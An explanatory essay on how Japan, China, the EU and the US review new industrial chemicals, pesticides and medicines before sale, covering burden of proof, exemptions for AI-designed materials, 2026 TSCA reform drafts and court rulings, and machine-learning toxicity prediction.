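In 1968 people in western Japan began to develop severe acne, numbness and exhaustion after eating rice-bran oil made by the Kanemi company. The factory heated its oil with pipes full of PCBs, and the PCBs had leaked into the oil. Hundreds of thousands of chickens had already died that year after eating feed made from a by-product of the same process, but the oil stayed on sale for months. About 14,000 people reported symptoms, and the government eventually recognised more than 2,000 of them as victims.

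The poisoning began suddenly and had a single source, but it drew attention to PCBs just as scientists were finding them in fish and wildlife. In 1973 Japan passed the world's first law requiring new industrial chemicals to be examined before sale.

The examination starts with the traits that made PCBs so hard to get rid of. The company tests whether microbes break the substance down within 28 days. If they do, the substance generally needs no further tests under this law. If they don't, the company measures how much the substance builds up in fish, or estimates this from how it divides between octanol and water. A substance that persists but accumulates very little still needs short tests for toxicity to people and aquatic life. One that persists and accumulates heavily needs much longer toxicity studies, and the government can effectively ban it if those studies show harm. Officials have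 about three months to decide once they have the data.

This order saves money because companies spend the most on testing the substances that will be hardest to remove. It would do less to stop a substance that causes harm quickly and then disappears. The fish test can also miss PFAS that build up in people. Fish can get rid of PFOA through their gills, so it builds up very little in them, but it stays in human blood for years.

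Later research found that some of the most toxic chemicals in the Kanemi oil were dibenzofurans, which had formed when the PCBs were heated. Japan's examination covers transformation products that appear in the breakdown test. But that test uses microbes in water, so it would not show what forms in a hot pipe or in sunlight.

### China's registration system

China has required registration in some form since 2003 and last rewrote its rules in 2020. A company that makes or imports less than 1 tonne of a new substance a year files a record with the environment ministry. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, it needs a simplified registration, with data on persistence, accumulation and toxicity to aquatic life. At 10 tonnes or more, it needs a full registration, which adds health tests and a risk assessment. If the substance is highly hazardous, the company must also explain why society needs it.

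China therefore asks for accumulation data at a much lower volume than the EU normally does. It also makes companies wait for approval, which usually takes several months, whereas the EU lets them start unless ECHA objects.

### Pesticides

Pesticides are meant to kill living things, and farmers spread them over fields, so regulators require far more evidence for them. In the United States, a new active ingredient can need more than 100 studies, including two-year feeding studies in rats, a study of reproduction over two generations, and tests on birds, fish and bees. Companies must also measure how the chemical breaks down in soil, water and sunlight, and identify what it breaks down into.

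EPA reviews each pesticide at least every 15 years. The EU normally approves a new pesticide active substance for up to 10 years and renews approval for up to 15. It refuses substances that are both very persistent and very accumulative, with only narrow exceptions. Neither the US nor the EU sets an expiry date or a review schedule for industrial chemicals.

Regulators can miss a diffuse harm even after full testing. The EU approved three neonicotinoid insecticides after this kind of review, then banned their outdoor use in 2018 because of risks to bees. Early bee tests mainly measured whether a dose killed honeybees within a few days. They revealed much less about whether smaller doses made it harder for bees to find their way home or for wild colonies to produce queens.

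A product's intended use decides which law applies. The paint company from the first section could send EPA a notice that includes no test results for its water-repelling additive. To sell the same molecule as an algae killer, it would need a full set of pesticide studies, even though the same amount would wash off the wall.

### Medicines after thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often very short arms or legs. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the cause in 1961, and the company withdrew the drug that November.

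The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to show in controlled trials that a new drug worked, and to get FDA approval before selling it. The 2016 amendments to TSCA made a similar change to the approval process for industrial chemicals, but did not require companies to run tests.

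Thalidomide also changed the choice of test animals. It causes limb defects in rabbits but few obvious ones in rats and mice, so regulators now usually expect tests in pregnant animals of two species, one of them the rabbit.

Human trials give regulators evidence they almost never have for industrial chemicals, but the trials are short. For a drug that patients will take for years, an international guideline recommends that about 1,500 people take it before approval, including at least 100 who take it for a year. Suppose a drug harms 1 in 1,000 patients. If the harm appears quickly, a trial of 1,500 people has a 78% chance of including at least one case. If it appears only after a year of use, the group of 100 has about a 10% chance.

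Doctors identified thalidomide's harm within about four years because it appeared at birth and was easy to see. Today's rules would probably also stop DES, because it did not prevent miscarriages, but no ordinary trial would follow the children long enough to find the cancer it caused in some daughters.

Medicines get much less testing for effects on the environment. In the EU, a company first estimates how much of a human medicine will reach rivers. The standard calculation assumes that 1% of people take the drug every day, that each person produces 200 litres of waste water a day and that rivers dilute it tenfold. With a daily dose of 2 milligrams, the result is:

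(2 mg × 0.01) / (200 litres × 10) = 0.00001 mg per litre, or 0.01 micrograms per litre

At that level or above, the company has to test how the drug breaks down and how it affects aquatic life. But in a Canadian experiment, about half that concentration of the synthetic oestrogen in contraceptive pills caused a lake's minnow population to collapse. The EU therefore requires tests for drugs that may act like hormones, whatever the dose. Even so, environmental harm alone was not a reason to refuse approval of a human medicine under the EU's 2001 directive, although it could be for a veterinary medicine.

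### The rules compared

The costs below are rough. Those for pesticides and medicines include discovery and development, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| | What triggers review | Required tests | Persistence and long-term effects | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial chemicals | Any new substance, unless exempt | None in advance | Tested only if EPA requires it | Fee of $37,000 for a large company, plus any tests | 90 days by law, often more than a year |
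| EU (REACH) | 1 tonne a year per company | More at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes | Simple breakdown test at 1 tonne, half-life usually at 100 tonnes, cancer studies rarely | From tens of thousands of euros to more than €1 million | Three weeks after filing |
| Japan | Any new substance, with easier rules for low volumes | Breakdown, then accumulation, then toxicity | Persistence comes first; long toxicity studies only for the worst cases | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | About three months after filing |
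| China | Simplified registration at 1 tonne, full at 10 tonnes | Environmental tests, then health tests | Persistence and accumulation at 1 tonne | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Several months |
| Pesticides | Every new active ingredient | Full set, often more than 100 studies | Half-lives, breakdown products and two-year animal studies | About $300 million | 10 years or more, including about 2 to 4 of review |
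| Medicines | Every new drug | Animal studies and human trials | Cancer studies for long-term drugs, limited environmental tests | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | About 10 years, including about 1 of review |

Cost is one reason governments don't test every industrial chemical the way they test pesticides. Even the EU's top tier of tests costs roughly €1 million a substance, so applying it to the 404 submissions EPA received in fiscal 2025 would have cost about €400 million. If AI raised submissions tenfold, the bill would be about €4 billion a year. Many low-volume products would never earn enough to pay for the tests. Japan's approach of testing persistence first would be much cheaper to apply to every substance, but it would leave more gaps.

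### What escapes full review

Every country lets some new substances skip part or all of this process. For AI-designed materials, these exemptions matter more than the rules themselves, because many of them are polymers, alloys or solids for use inside devices.

| Exemption | How it works | AI-designed materials it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Polymers | The US requires no notice in advance for many large polymers. The EU registers their building blocks instead. | Plastics, coatings, battery membranes |
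| Low volumes | The US offers a shorter review up to 10 tonnes a year. The EU requires no registration below 1 tonne. | Fragrances, chip-making chemicals, battery additives |
| Research | Companies can make small amounts for experiments without full review. | Nearly everything a robotic laboratory makes |
| Finished articles | The US requires no notice for a new substance inside an imported article. The EU mainly requires registration if the article is meant to release it. | Crystals in batteries, magnets, solar panels and chips |
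| Mixtures and known substances | Authorities usually treat an alloy as a mixture of its metals. The US covers many glasses and ceramics with broad existing entries. | New alloys, glasses and ceramics, and smaller particles of a listed substance |

There are good reasons for some of these exemptions. Most polymer molecules are too large to pass easily into living cells. But a polymer can break into small fragments or release smaller molecules, and a review of its building blocks may not reveal this. EPA stopped allowing the exemption for certain fluorinated polymers in 2010, partly because they might break down into PFAS such as PFOA.

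The research exemption is also sensible when a laboratory makes a few milligrams and handles its waste properly. A robotic laboratory can make thousands of samples in a week, and fully reviewing each one would be pointless because almost none will reach the market. The danger is greater at the next stage, when a product is sold in small amounts in many places.

In the United States, EPA does review low-volume products. A company that makes up to 10,000 kilograms a year can ask for an exemption, and EPA has 30 days to decide. Of the exemption requests it finished reviewing from June 2016 to April 2025, EPA granted 79% and denied 14%. EPA says it left many low-volume cases unreviewed for months before it began clearing the backlog.

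Ten tonnes a year is not always a small amount for a persistent substance, as the European example above showed. The 2024 US rule barring PFAS and certain other persistent chemicals from the exemption therefore closed an important gap.

The exemption for finished articles is harder to defend when harm is delayed. A crystal sealed inside a battery may not expose anyone while the battery works, but ten years later somebody has to shred, burn or bury the battery. The factory that made it may be in another country, and the authorities where it becomes waste may have no test data on the crystal.

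Regulators sometimes treat a new form of a familiar element as a new substance. Graphene and graphite are both carbon, but EPA has reviewed graphene products as new chemicals. In November 2026 it proposed requiring companies to give 90 days' notice before starting certain new uses of 19 substances, including graphene platelets (Salley, 2026, *EPA proposes advance-notice rules for 19 industrial chemicals*). But EPA doesn't usually treat a substance already on its list as new just because the particles are smaller. The EU requires companies to provide separate information on the nanoscale forms of the substances they register.

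### A cooling fluid for data centres

Suppose an AI system designs a fluorinated liquid for cooling computers. Operators submerge their servers in the liquid, which boils and carries the heat away, and the vapour then condenses on a cold surface. The liquid must not burn, conduct electricity or react with the equipment, so the molecule is designed to be very stable. A company expects to sell 5 tonnes a year in each of the United States, the EU and Japan.

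5 tonnes is below the US limit for the low-volume exemption, but if the fluid meets EPA's definition of PFAS, the company has to send a full notice instead. OMB.report lists PFAS makers in this position as one of the two main groups that the 2024 rule would affect. EPA's definition is narrower than the one European authorities generally use, so a fluid with only one fully fluorinated carbon atom might still qualify for the exemption.

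The company can send the full notice without testing the fluid. EPA might then require tests, restrict the fluid to sealed equipment or limit releases into water. The company could also ask EPA to review its notice sooner. In September 2025, EPA announced that it would prioritise new chemicals for qualifying data-centre projects, starting with submissions received on the 29th (EPA, 2025). The company must name the data centre where it will use the chemical. According to Jones Day's *EPA Prioritizes TSCA Review of New Chemicals Used in Data Centers* (2025), it also needs a real connection to somebody who is planning the project and has taken concrete steps towards it.

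Few companies have used this route. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Offer to Prioritize Data Center Chemicals Finds Few Takers* (2026) reported that EPA had accepted only one chemical for priority review by 20 February 2026. Priority does not change the tests a company must run, but with the same number of staff, other chemicals wait longer, including any that would replace more harmful ones.

In the EU, the company must register the fluid and submit the test results required for the lowest tier. The fluid would almost certainly fail the 28-day breakdown test, but this would not prevent its registration. The company would not normally have to measure the fluid's half-life, test whether it builds up in fish or expose animals to it for more than a short time. The company could start selling the fluid three weeks after submitting a complete file. A separate, wider EU restriction on PFAS might later stop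 the sales.

In Japan, the company could use a route for volumes up to 10 tonnes a year. It would have to show whether the fluid breaks down and whether it accumulates. If the fluid persisted but did not accumulate much, the company could sell it without toxicity tests, as long as estimated releases from all companies stayed below a national limit. If the fluid accumulated strongly, the company could not use this route.

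Of the three, therefore, only Japan would always require evidence about accumulation before the first sale at this volume. EPA could demand the same evidence, and more, but only if it chose to. None of the three would automatically require a study of what the escaped vapour turns into in the atmosphere. The breakdown product can be a persistent PFAS even if the original fluid disappears from the air, as with the newest refrigerants.

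The 5-tonne figure also understates how much fluid is in use. If operators lost 2% of their fluid to leaks each year and kept the rest, they would have about 45 tonnes in their tanks after ten years and would be leaking 0.9 tonnes a year. After twenty years they would have about 82 tonnes and be leaking 1.6 tonnes a year. The company would still be selling 5 tonnes a year, which would keep it in the EU's lowest tier.

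Sealed tanks reduce the danger if the fluid stays inside and somebody destroys it when the equipment wears out. EPA has used a similar argument to speed up reviews of PFAS for making computer chips, saying that "closed-loop" systems limit releases. Critics reply that chip factories release large amounts of PFAS waste into air and water, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA accelerates semiconductor PFAS approvals amid pollution concerns*. Measurements at the factories could settle much of this dispute, but premarket review relies on a forecast of what the factories will release.

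### Two chip-making chemicals approved before testing

In August 2026, CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club asked a federal appeals court to review EPA orders that let companies make and use two new chemicals for making semiconductors. Each order limits how long a company can manufacture the chemical without submitting certain test results, according to Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*. A group of companies that make photoacid generators, which release acid when light strikes them and help print circuits on chips, can submit the results on a manufacturer's behalf.

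Earthjustice's *Groups Sue EPA Over Approval of Toxic Semiconductor Chemicals* argues that EPA broke the law by approving the chemicals without knowing how dangerous they were. It says the agency identified possible risks of cancer, nerve damage and sudden death, but lacked the information to calculate them. The Sierra Club adds that the chemicals may be persistent, accumulative and toxic. Earthjustice represents the two groups suing EPA, so this is one side's account of the agency's findings.

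The notice numbers show that the companies submitted both chemicals in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. EPA therefore approved them in less than 11 months, while most of the notices then pending had been waiting for more than a year.

When EPA approves a chemical on condition that companies test it, income from early sales can pay for tests that a small producer could not otherwise afford, and EPA gets data that an ordinary notice might never provide. This arrangement works best for a chemical that breaks down quickly. If these two chemicals are as persistent as the Sierra Club suspects, any amount released before the test results arrive will remain in the environment long after production stops.

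## Who has to prove what

EPA let companies sell the two chip-making chemicals while important test results were still missing. Under pesticide law, a gap like that would normally have kept a product off the market. The difference is the burden of proof, which combines three rules: who pays for the evidence, what standard it must meet, and what happens if nobody has it.

For delayed harm, the rule on missing evidence usually matters most. Suppose the paint additive causes an illness that appears 20 years after exposure. Five years after the first sale, no study of patients could show this, whoever paid for it. If missing evidence counts in the additive's favour, the additive stays on sale for at least another 15 years. If it counts against the additive, the company must find another way to show that the additive is safe.

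### The three rules in each law

| | Who pays for evidence | What somebody must show | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA before 2016, new substances | Company, but only for data it already has | EPA must show a possible unreasonable risk | Sales can start after 90 days |
| TSCA before 2016, existing substances | Mostly EPA | EPA must show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy | Sales continue |
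| TSCA since 2016, new substances | Company, if EPA orders tests | EPA must find a substance "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, or act | EPA must restrict the substance |
| TSCA since 2016, existing substances | Companies and taxpayers | EPA must show an unreasonable risk, ignoring cost | Sales continue |
| REACH registration | Company | Company must file the required data and, from 10 tonnes, a safety report | No sales |
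| REACH restriction | Mostly public authorities | Authorities must show an unacceptable risk | Sales continue |
| Pesticides | Company | Company must show that the risks are acceptable | No approval |
| Medicines | Company | Company must show that the drug works and is safe enough for its use | No approval |

Before 2016, EPA could require tests on an existing chemical only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed, according to a court opinion published by Justia. EPA therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could require the tests that might provide it, and a company that did no tests was fairly safe from regulation. GAO found in 2005 that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when EPA began its reviews.

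The 2016 amendments changed all three rules for new chemicals. EPA can now order tests more easily and charge much higher fees than the old maximum of $2,500. The fees cover part of the cost of its reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). EPA must also restrict any new chemical that it has too little information to evaluate.

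Congress changed the standard for existing chemicals, so EPA must judge their risk without considering cost, as the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in a case about the solvent methylene chloride. But an untested chemical still stays on sale until EPA proves its case. EPA can order tests, but as of June 2026 it had issued no order under its main testing authority since October 2024, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

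In the EU, the burden of proof shifts from companies to public authorities after registration. Companies must submit data before they can sell a substance ("no data, no market"), but to restrict a registered substance, authorities have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk that calls for action across the EU. Governments may therefore have to find out for themselves what a persistent substance in the lowest tonnage tier does in rivers.

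For pesticides, the burden of proof stays with the company. A company that wants to keep a pesticide on the US market has to persuade EPA that the product is acceptable, even when EPA starts the cancellation case. EPA cancelled most uses of DDT on this basis in 1972. In the EU, Bayer challenged the first restrictions on neonicotinoids, imposed in 2013, and lost its final appeal in 2021. The judges held that the European Commission could act before the science was certain.

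Under American drug law, a company needs "substantial evidence" to sell a drug. TSCA uses the same phrase but puts the burden on EPA, which needs such evidence to defend a restriction in court.

### The asbestos ban that failed in court

In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA ordered companies to phase out almost all asbestos products. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. Judge Smith accepted that asbestos causes fatal diseases but ruled that EPA had not met the standard in the 1976 act.

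The act told EPA to use the least burdensome restriction that gave enough protection. EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, but had not properly assessed the options in between, such as warning labels or limits on dust. The court also wanted the benefits for each product to justify the costs. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save three lives, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The judges criticised EPA for paying too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, including brakes that might work less well.

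Two parts of the ruling made it especially hard to justify rules against delayed harm. First, EPA had quantified costs and benefits only up to 2000 and wanted to count later benefits without quantifying them. The court said that unquantified benefits could decide only close cases. Second, the court said that if EPA discounted future costs, meaning that it counted them for less than present ones, it should do the same for lives saved. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after exposure. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a death 40 years from now counts for only 31% as much as preventing one today.

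The court had a reasonable point about substitutes, and about spending tens of millions of dollars to save one life when the same money could save more elsewhere. But EPA had unusually strong evidence, including decades of studies and thousands of deaths. If that was not enough, a regulator had little hope of banning a substance whose victims had not yet fallen ill. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes how the ruling led EPA to give this power a low priority. EPA did not complete another ban of an existing chemical under it until 2019, after Congress had removed the "least burdensome" requirement.

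### How sure should a regulator be?

Suppose a regulator must either allow or ban a substance and thinks that it is harmful with probability p. Let B be the loss from banning a safe substance, and H the loss from allowing a harmful one. On average, a ban loses (1 − p)B and permission loses pH. The regulator should choose the ban if

pH > (1 − p)B

Solving for p gives the threshold above which a ban is the better choice:

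p* = B / (B + H)

| H compared with B | Threshold p* |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, so it is the right standard only when wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. That is a fair assumption in an ordinary lawsuit over money, where wrongly taking €1,000 from one person is about as bad as wrongly denying €1,000 to another, but a poor one for a substance that could contaminate a country's drinking water.

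Suppose banning the paint additive would cost €50 million if it were safe, allowing it would cost €1 billion if it were harmful, and the chance of harm is 15%. The expected cost is then €150 million for allowing it and €42.5 million for banning it. A regulator who had to show that harm was more likely than not would still have to allow it. With 100 such additives, that standard would lead to about €15 billion of damage to avoid losing €4.25 billion of benefits.

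If the chance of harm were only 3%, banning all 100 would be the mistake, because it would lose €4.85 billion of benefits to prevent €3 billion of damage.

Regulators can also restrict a chemical's uses instead of banning it or fully permitting it. Suppose EPA could limit the additive to uses that kept 90% of its benefits and prevented 80% of the harm. The restriction would cost €5 million if the additive were safe and save €800 million if it were harmful, so it would be worthwhile if the probability of the additive being harmful were above about 0.6%. EPA therefore has reason to restrict many new chemicals that are probably safe.

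Engler argues that such restrictions cost far more than they seem to. Missing records can lead to a fine of nearly $50,000 a day, even if nobody was harmed, so customers buy an older, unrestricted chemical instead. If every customer did this, the restriction would cost the full €50 million and the threshold would rise to about 6%. EPA could lower the cost of its restrictions by simplifying the paperwork, without changing the burden of proof.

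### When a mistake cannot be undone

The formula treats the decision as final, but a regulator can often wait for a test. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has extra value when a decision cannot be reversed and better information is coming, even for someone who is not especially afraid of risk.

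Suppose a two-year test will reveal whether a substance is harmful. If the substance is safe, waiting for the result loses two years of benefits, D. If it is harmful, selling it during the test causes damage R, which includes all later damage from the amount released in those two years. By the same reasoning as before, waiting is better if p, the probability that the substance is harmful, is above D/(D + R).

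A substance's half-life can greatly affect R. A molecule with a half-life of 20 days lasts 29 days on average, and one with a half-life of 20 years lasts 29 years. If both do the same damage for each day they are present, the long-lived substance does 365 times as much damage per tonne. If D and R are equal for the short-lived substance, its threshold for waiting is 50%. With the same benefits and releases, the threshold for the long-lived one is about 0.3%.

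Real damage may not grow in proportion to time. But even if the long-lived substance did only 10 times as much damage per tonne, its threshold would be about 9%.

Waiting is less useful if the test cannot find the harm. Two years is long enough to show that a substance is persistent, but not that it causes cancer after 20 years. Delay can also do permanent damage, for example when a patient dies before a good drug is approved.

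### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators should sometimes act before they have proof of harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to put off cost-effective prevention. Campaigners and scientists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

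The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, accepts the mild version but argues that strong versions give no guidance. Allowing a new product and banning it both carry risks, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both. Strict drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but makes others wait for good ones. Sunstein thinks people overlook such losses because a new danger is more vivid than a familiar one.

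His objection changes the value of B in the formula. If the paint additive would replace an older coating that will do €400 million of damage, banning a safe additive loses €450 million instead of €50 million. The threshold then rises from 4.8% to 31%. Current US law makes this problem worse, because missing evidence counts against a new chemical but in favour of an old one. A company can find it easier to keep selling a poorly studied solvent than to introduce a safer one.

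Supporters of precaution can reply that regulators hear much more about B than about H. A company knows what a ban would cost it and can pay lawyers to explain this, whereas people who might fall ill in 30 years do not know who they are. A rule that favours caution could correct this imbalance, though it could also overcorrect.

Sunstein himself supports extra caution about catastrophic and irreversible harm, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the numbers and about which side should lose when nobody can estimate them. For a persistent substance with widespread releases and an adequate substitute, H is probably large compared with B, and the case for putting the burden of proof on the company is strong. The case is much weaker for a product that breaks down quickly and replaces something worse.

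### How often are alarms false?

If regulators often restricted safe substances, that would be a reason to ask for stronger proof of harm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) looked for such mistakes by searching books and articles for cases that other writers had called false alarms. They found 88, then checked whether a government had acted as a precaution in each case and whether later evidence had shown that the action was unnecessary.

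Only four cases passed both tests. Two were the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate people against a swine flu epidemic that never came and a response to a maize disease. The other two concerned food irradiation and the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats through a process researchers later judged irrelevant to people. In most of the remaining cases, the danger was real, scientists were still unsure, or no government had regulated.

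The review is good evidence that many famous "false alarms" are mislabeled. But its figure of 4 in 88, or about 5%, is not an error rate for all restrictions, because the 88 cases were examples that critics had chosen to write about, and Hansen and Tickner had to judge each one themselves. A substance that a company abandoned because of strict rules would probably not appear on any list. Researchers also seldom keep testing whether a banned product was safe, so some false alarms will stay in the unresolved group.

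The low number could also mean that regulators have been too slow to act. If a regulator banned every substance with more than a 5% chance of causing harm, many of the bans would prove unnecessary, including about 19 in 20 of those on substances that only just passed the threshold. If H were 20 times B, a policy that never produced false alarms would be far too lenient. The review therefore gives some reason to act earlier than in the past, but not to expect that early action will nearly always prove justified.

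### What Congress considered in 2026

In 2026, Republicans in both houses of Congress released drafts that would have changed the burden of proof under TSCA. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) published its draft in January, and the Senate's environment committee followed in February.

| | Law since 2016 | House draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which future uses count | Uses that EPA can "reasonably" foresee | Only uses that are "more likely than not" | Not "merely hypothetical" uses; EPA needs a "cognizable basis" to foresee a use |
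| New chemicals that may present an unreasonable risk | EPA must restrict them | EPA may restrict them, if the risk is "more likely than not" to occur | EPA could not act on common hazards such as irritation |
| Reviews of existing chemicals | No set probability | Only hazards and exposures "more likely than not" to result in unreasonable risk | Adds expert peer review |
| How far restrictions must go | Until the risk is no longer unreasonable | "Minimize" the risk as far as "reasonably feasible" | No change |

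The House draft used a lower standard in one place. To act against a new chemical that it had found to present an unreasonable risk, EPA would have needed a "reasonable likelihood" that the risk would occur. Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate draft also had a "more likely than not" threshold, but Latham & Watkins, who quote the Senate draft's main definitions, do not mention one.

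Lawyers could argue about what it means for a risk to be more likely than not, since a risk is already a chance of harm. A 10% chance of contaminating a river might count as a risk that certainly exists. But Latham & Watkins read the House wording on existing chemicals as excluding anything with less than a 50% chance of resulting in unreasonable risk. On that reading, the House wording fits only cases where H and B are equal.

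The House draft would also have changed what happens when evidence is missing. At present, EPA must restrict a new chemical if it lacks enough information about it. Under the draft, EPA would also have had to show either a probable risk or large production with substantial releases or exposure, and even then it could have chosen not to act.

EPA would have had to give computer models the least weight of any evidence, but companies would still not have had to run tests in advance. For a new molecule with no test results and no close chemical relatives, EPA would have had little evidence other than those models.

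The House draft would have made it harder for EPA to order tests on chemicals that harm wildlife but reach few people. EPA can now order tests on a chemical made in large quantities if it enters the environment in substantial amounts or if many people are exposed. The draft replaced "or" with "and". EPA could still have ordered tests by showing that a chemical may pose an unreasonable risk, but for a chemical like the one from tyres that killed coho salmon, it would have needed to suspect that risk before it could order tests.

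The Senate draft was narrower. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”* says the draft would have sorted new chemicals into four tiers, with faster reviews for familiar ones. Companies could also have paid EPA-accredited assessors to check a chemical first. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft left the review of existing chemicals largely unchanged.

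Its list of common hazards included "unreactive dust". Asbestos is also largely unreactive, but it harms people through the shape and durability of its fibres. The exclusion covered only well-understood hazards, so EPA could still have argued that a new fibre was different, but only if it had noticed the difference.

Industry's main complaint is that EPA restricts nearly every new chemical, which Engler compares to making every swimmer use a shark cage because sharks live in the sea. He reports that companies told EPA they had started making or importing 364 new chemicals in 2015 and 42 in 2025. Slow reviews and business conditions may explain part of that drop. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for firm deadlines and for reviews based on how chip factories actually use chemicals, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation,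 Focusing on New Chemical Review*.

Engler's best examples concern irritation, burns and fire, which people notice at once. He agrees that EPA should protect people from "invisible hazards" such as damage to reproduction. The Senate draft partly followed this distinction, but the House draft would have applied its higher standard to both kinds of hazard. It would therefore have done the most damage in cases where evidence takes longest to emerge.

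Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, supported simpler reviews for chemicals similar to known ones. But she warned that the Senate draft could stop EPA from getting the data it needed. She also said about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year. A coalition of health and environmental groups argued that the draft would make it easier for toxic chemicals to enter homes and schools, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New Proposal in Congress Would Gut Key Provisions* (2026).

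Although their law firm represents chemical companies, Bergeson and Schmit doubted that the House draft of the TSCA amendments would win over health and environmental groups (*House Releases Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, 2026). Congress postponed the amendments as the November elections approached. The House draft would have renewed EPA's fee-collection authority for ten years, and the Senate draft for 20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Congress instead extended that authority only until 11 December 2026, Bergeson reports.

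### The East Fork ruling

In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the asbestos ban in 1991, struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent that can kill workers who breathe too much of it. The ruling, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, gave industry some of what the House draft had offered. The court also rejected the Sierra Club's request for stricter controls.

In 2020, EPA found that 47 of 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride posed an unreasonable risk to health, according to Bergeson and Engler (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. It later made a single finding for the whole chemical. The 2024 rule banned 40 uses and set strict conditions for the other 13, according to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*. It limited workers' average exposure over eight hours to 2 parts per million, compared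 with 25 under the existing workplace rule.

The judges ruled that EPA must assess each use separately and restrict it only as far as needed to remove the unreasonable risk. They also found too little evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Bergeson (2026) stresses in *The East Fork Decision* that "substantial evidence" under TSCA is a stricter test than courts apply to most federal agency decisions.

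Assessing each use separately can be fairer to safe uses, but it could miss diffuse harm. Suppose a lake can absorb 5 tonnes of a substance a year without damage, and 20 uses each release half a tonne. Together they release twice the safe amount, even though each use releases only a tenth of it. EPA might avoid this mistake by counting releases from the other uses as background when it assesses each use. *East Fork* concerned a solvent that mainly harms people working close to it, so it was not a good test of how courts would treat a substance that builds up from many sources.

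The ruling does not automatically undo other bans. On 19 November 2026, a different panel of the same court dismissed every challenge to EPA's 2024 ban on white asbestos. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, explained that neither the industry groups nor the union and health groups had shown they had the right to sue. The ban survived, but the court did not decide whether EPA's evidence was good enough.

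### Europe keeps its rules

The European Commission had planned for several years to revise REACH, but on 27 April 2026 it decided not to. Ideas it had discussed would have changed all three parts of the burden of proof. Companies would have had to supply information on more polymers. Regulators would have used a stricter safety margin to allow for exposure to several chemicals at once. Registrations would have expired after ten years unless companies renewed them, so a company could eventually have lost its right to sell because of old gaps in its data.

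Chemical companies argued that new duties would raise their costs when they were already struggling with expensive energy and foreign competition, and that they needed stable rules to invest. Environmental and health groups wanted the revision because people are exposed to mixtures, but regulators mostly judge chemicals one at a time. The Commission can still update many of the test requirements in the annexes without reopening the main law.

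## Predicting toxicity and persistence by computer

Computer prediction is the only one of EPA's methods for filling gaps in a new chemical's data that could easily keep pace with a hundredfold rise in submissions, because it takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Predictions are useful for small carbon-based molecules that resemble well-studied ones, but much less so for new kinds of substance and for slow or indirect harm.

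### From a structure to a harmful dose

To make predictions from a chemical's structure, researchers collect measurements on known chemicals, turn each molecule into a set of numbers, and train a model to predict the measurements from those numbers.

von Borries, Beckwith and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity*, built models that estimate how much of a chemical people can swallow each day before harm begins. The training data came from animal studies of 2,357 chemicals for harm to reproduction and development, and of about 1,900 for other harm except cancer. Software described each molecule by features such as its atoms and rings. The team then used a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts molecules by a series of questions, such as whether they contain more than six fluorine atoms.

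The output is a best estimate of the dose and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The team set the width of the range by comparing predictions with known results for chemicals held back from training. A typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about four for reproductive harm and five for other harm. For the median chemical, the top of the range was about 160 times the bottom for reproductive harm and 500 times for other harm.

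Part of this uncertainty comes from the animal tests, and a better algorithm could not remove that part. Results differ so much between experiments and species that the doses in the training data were uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

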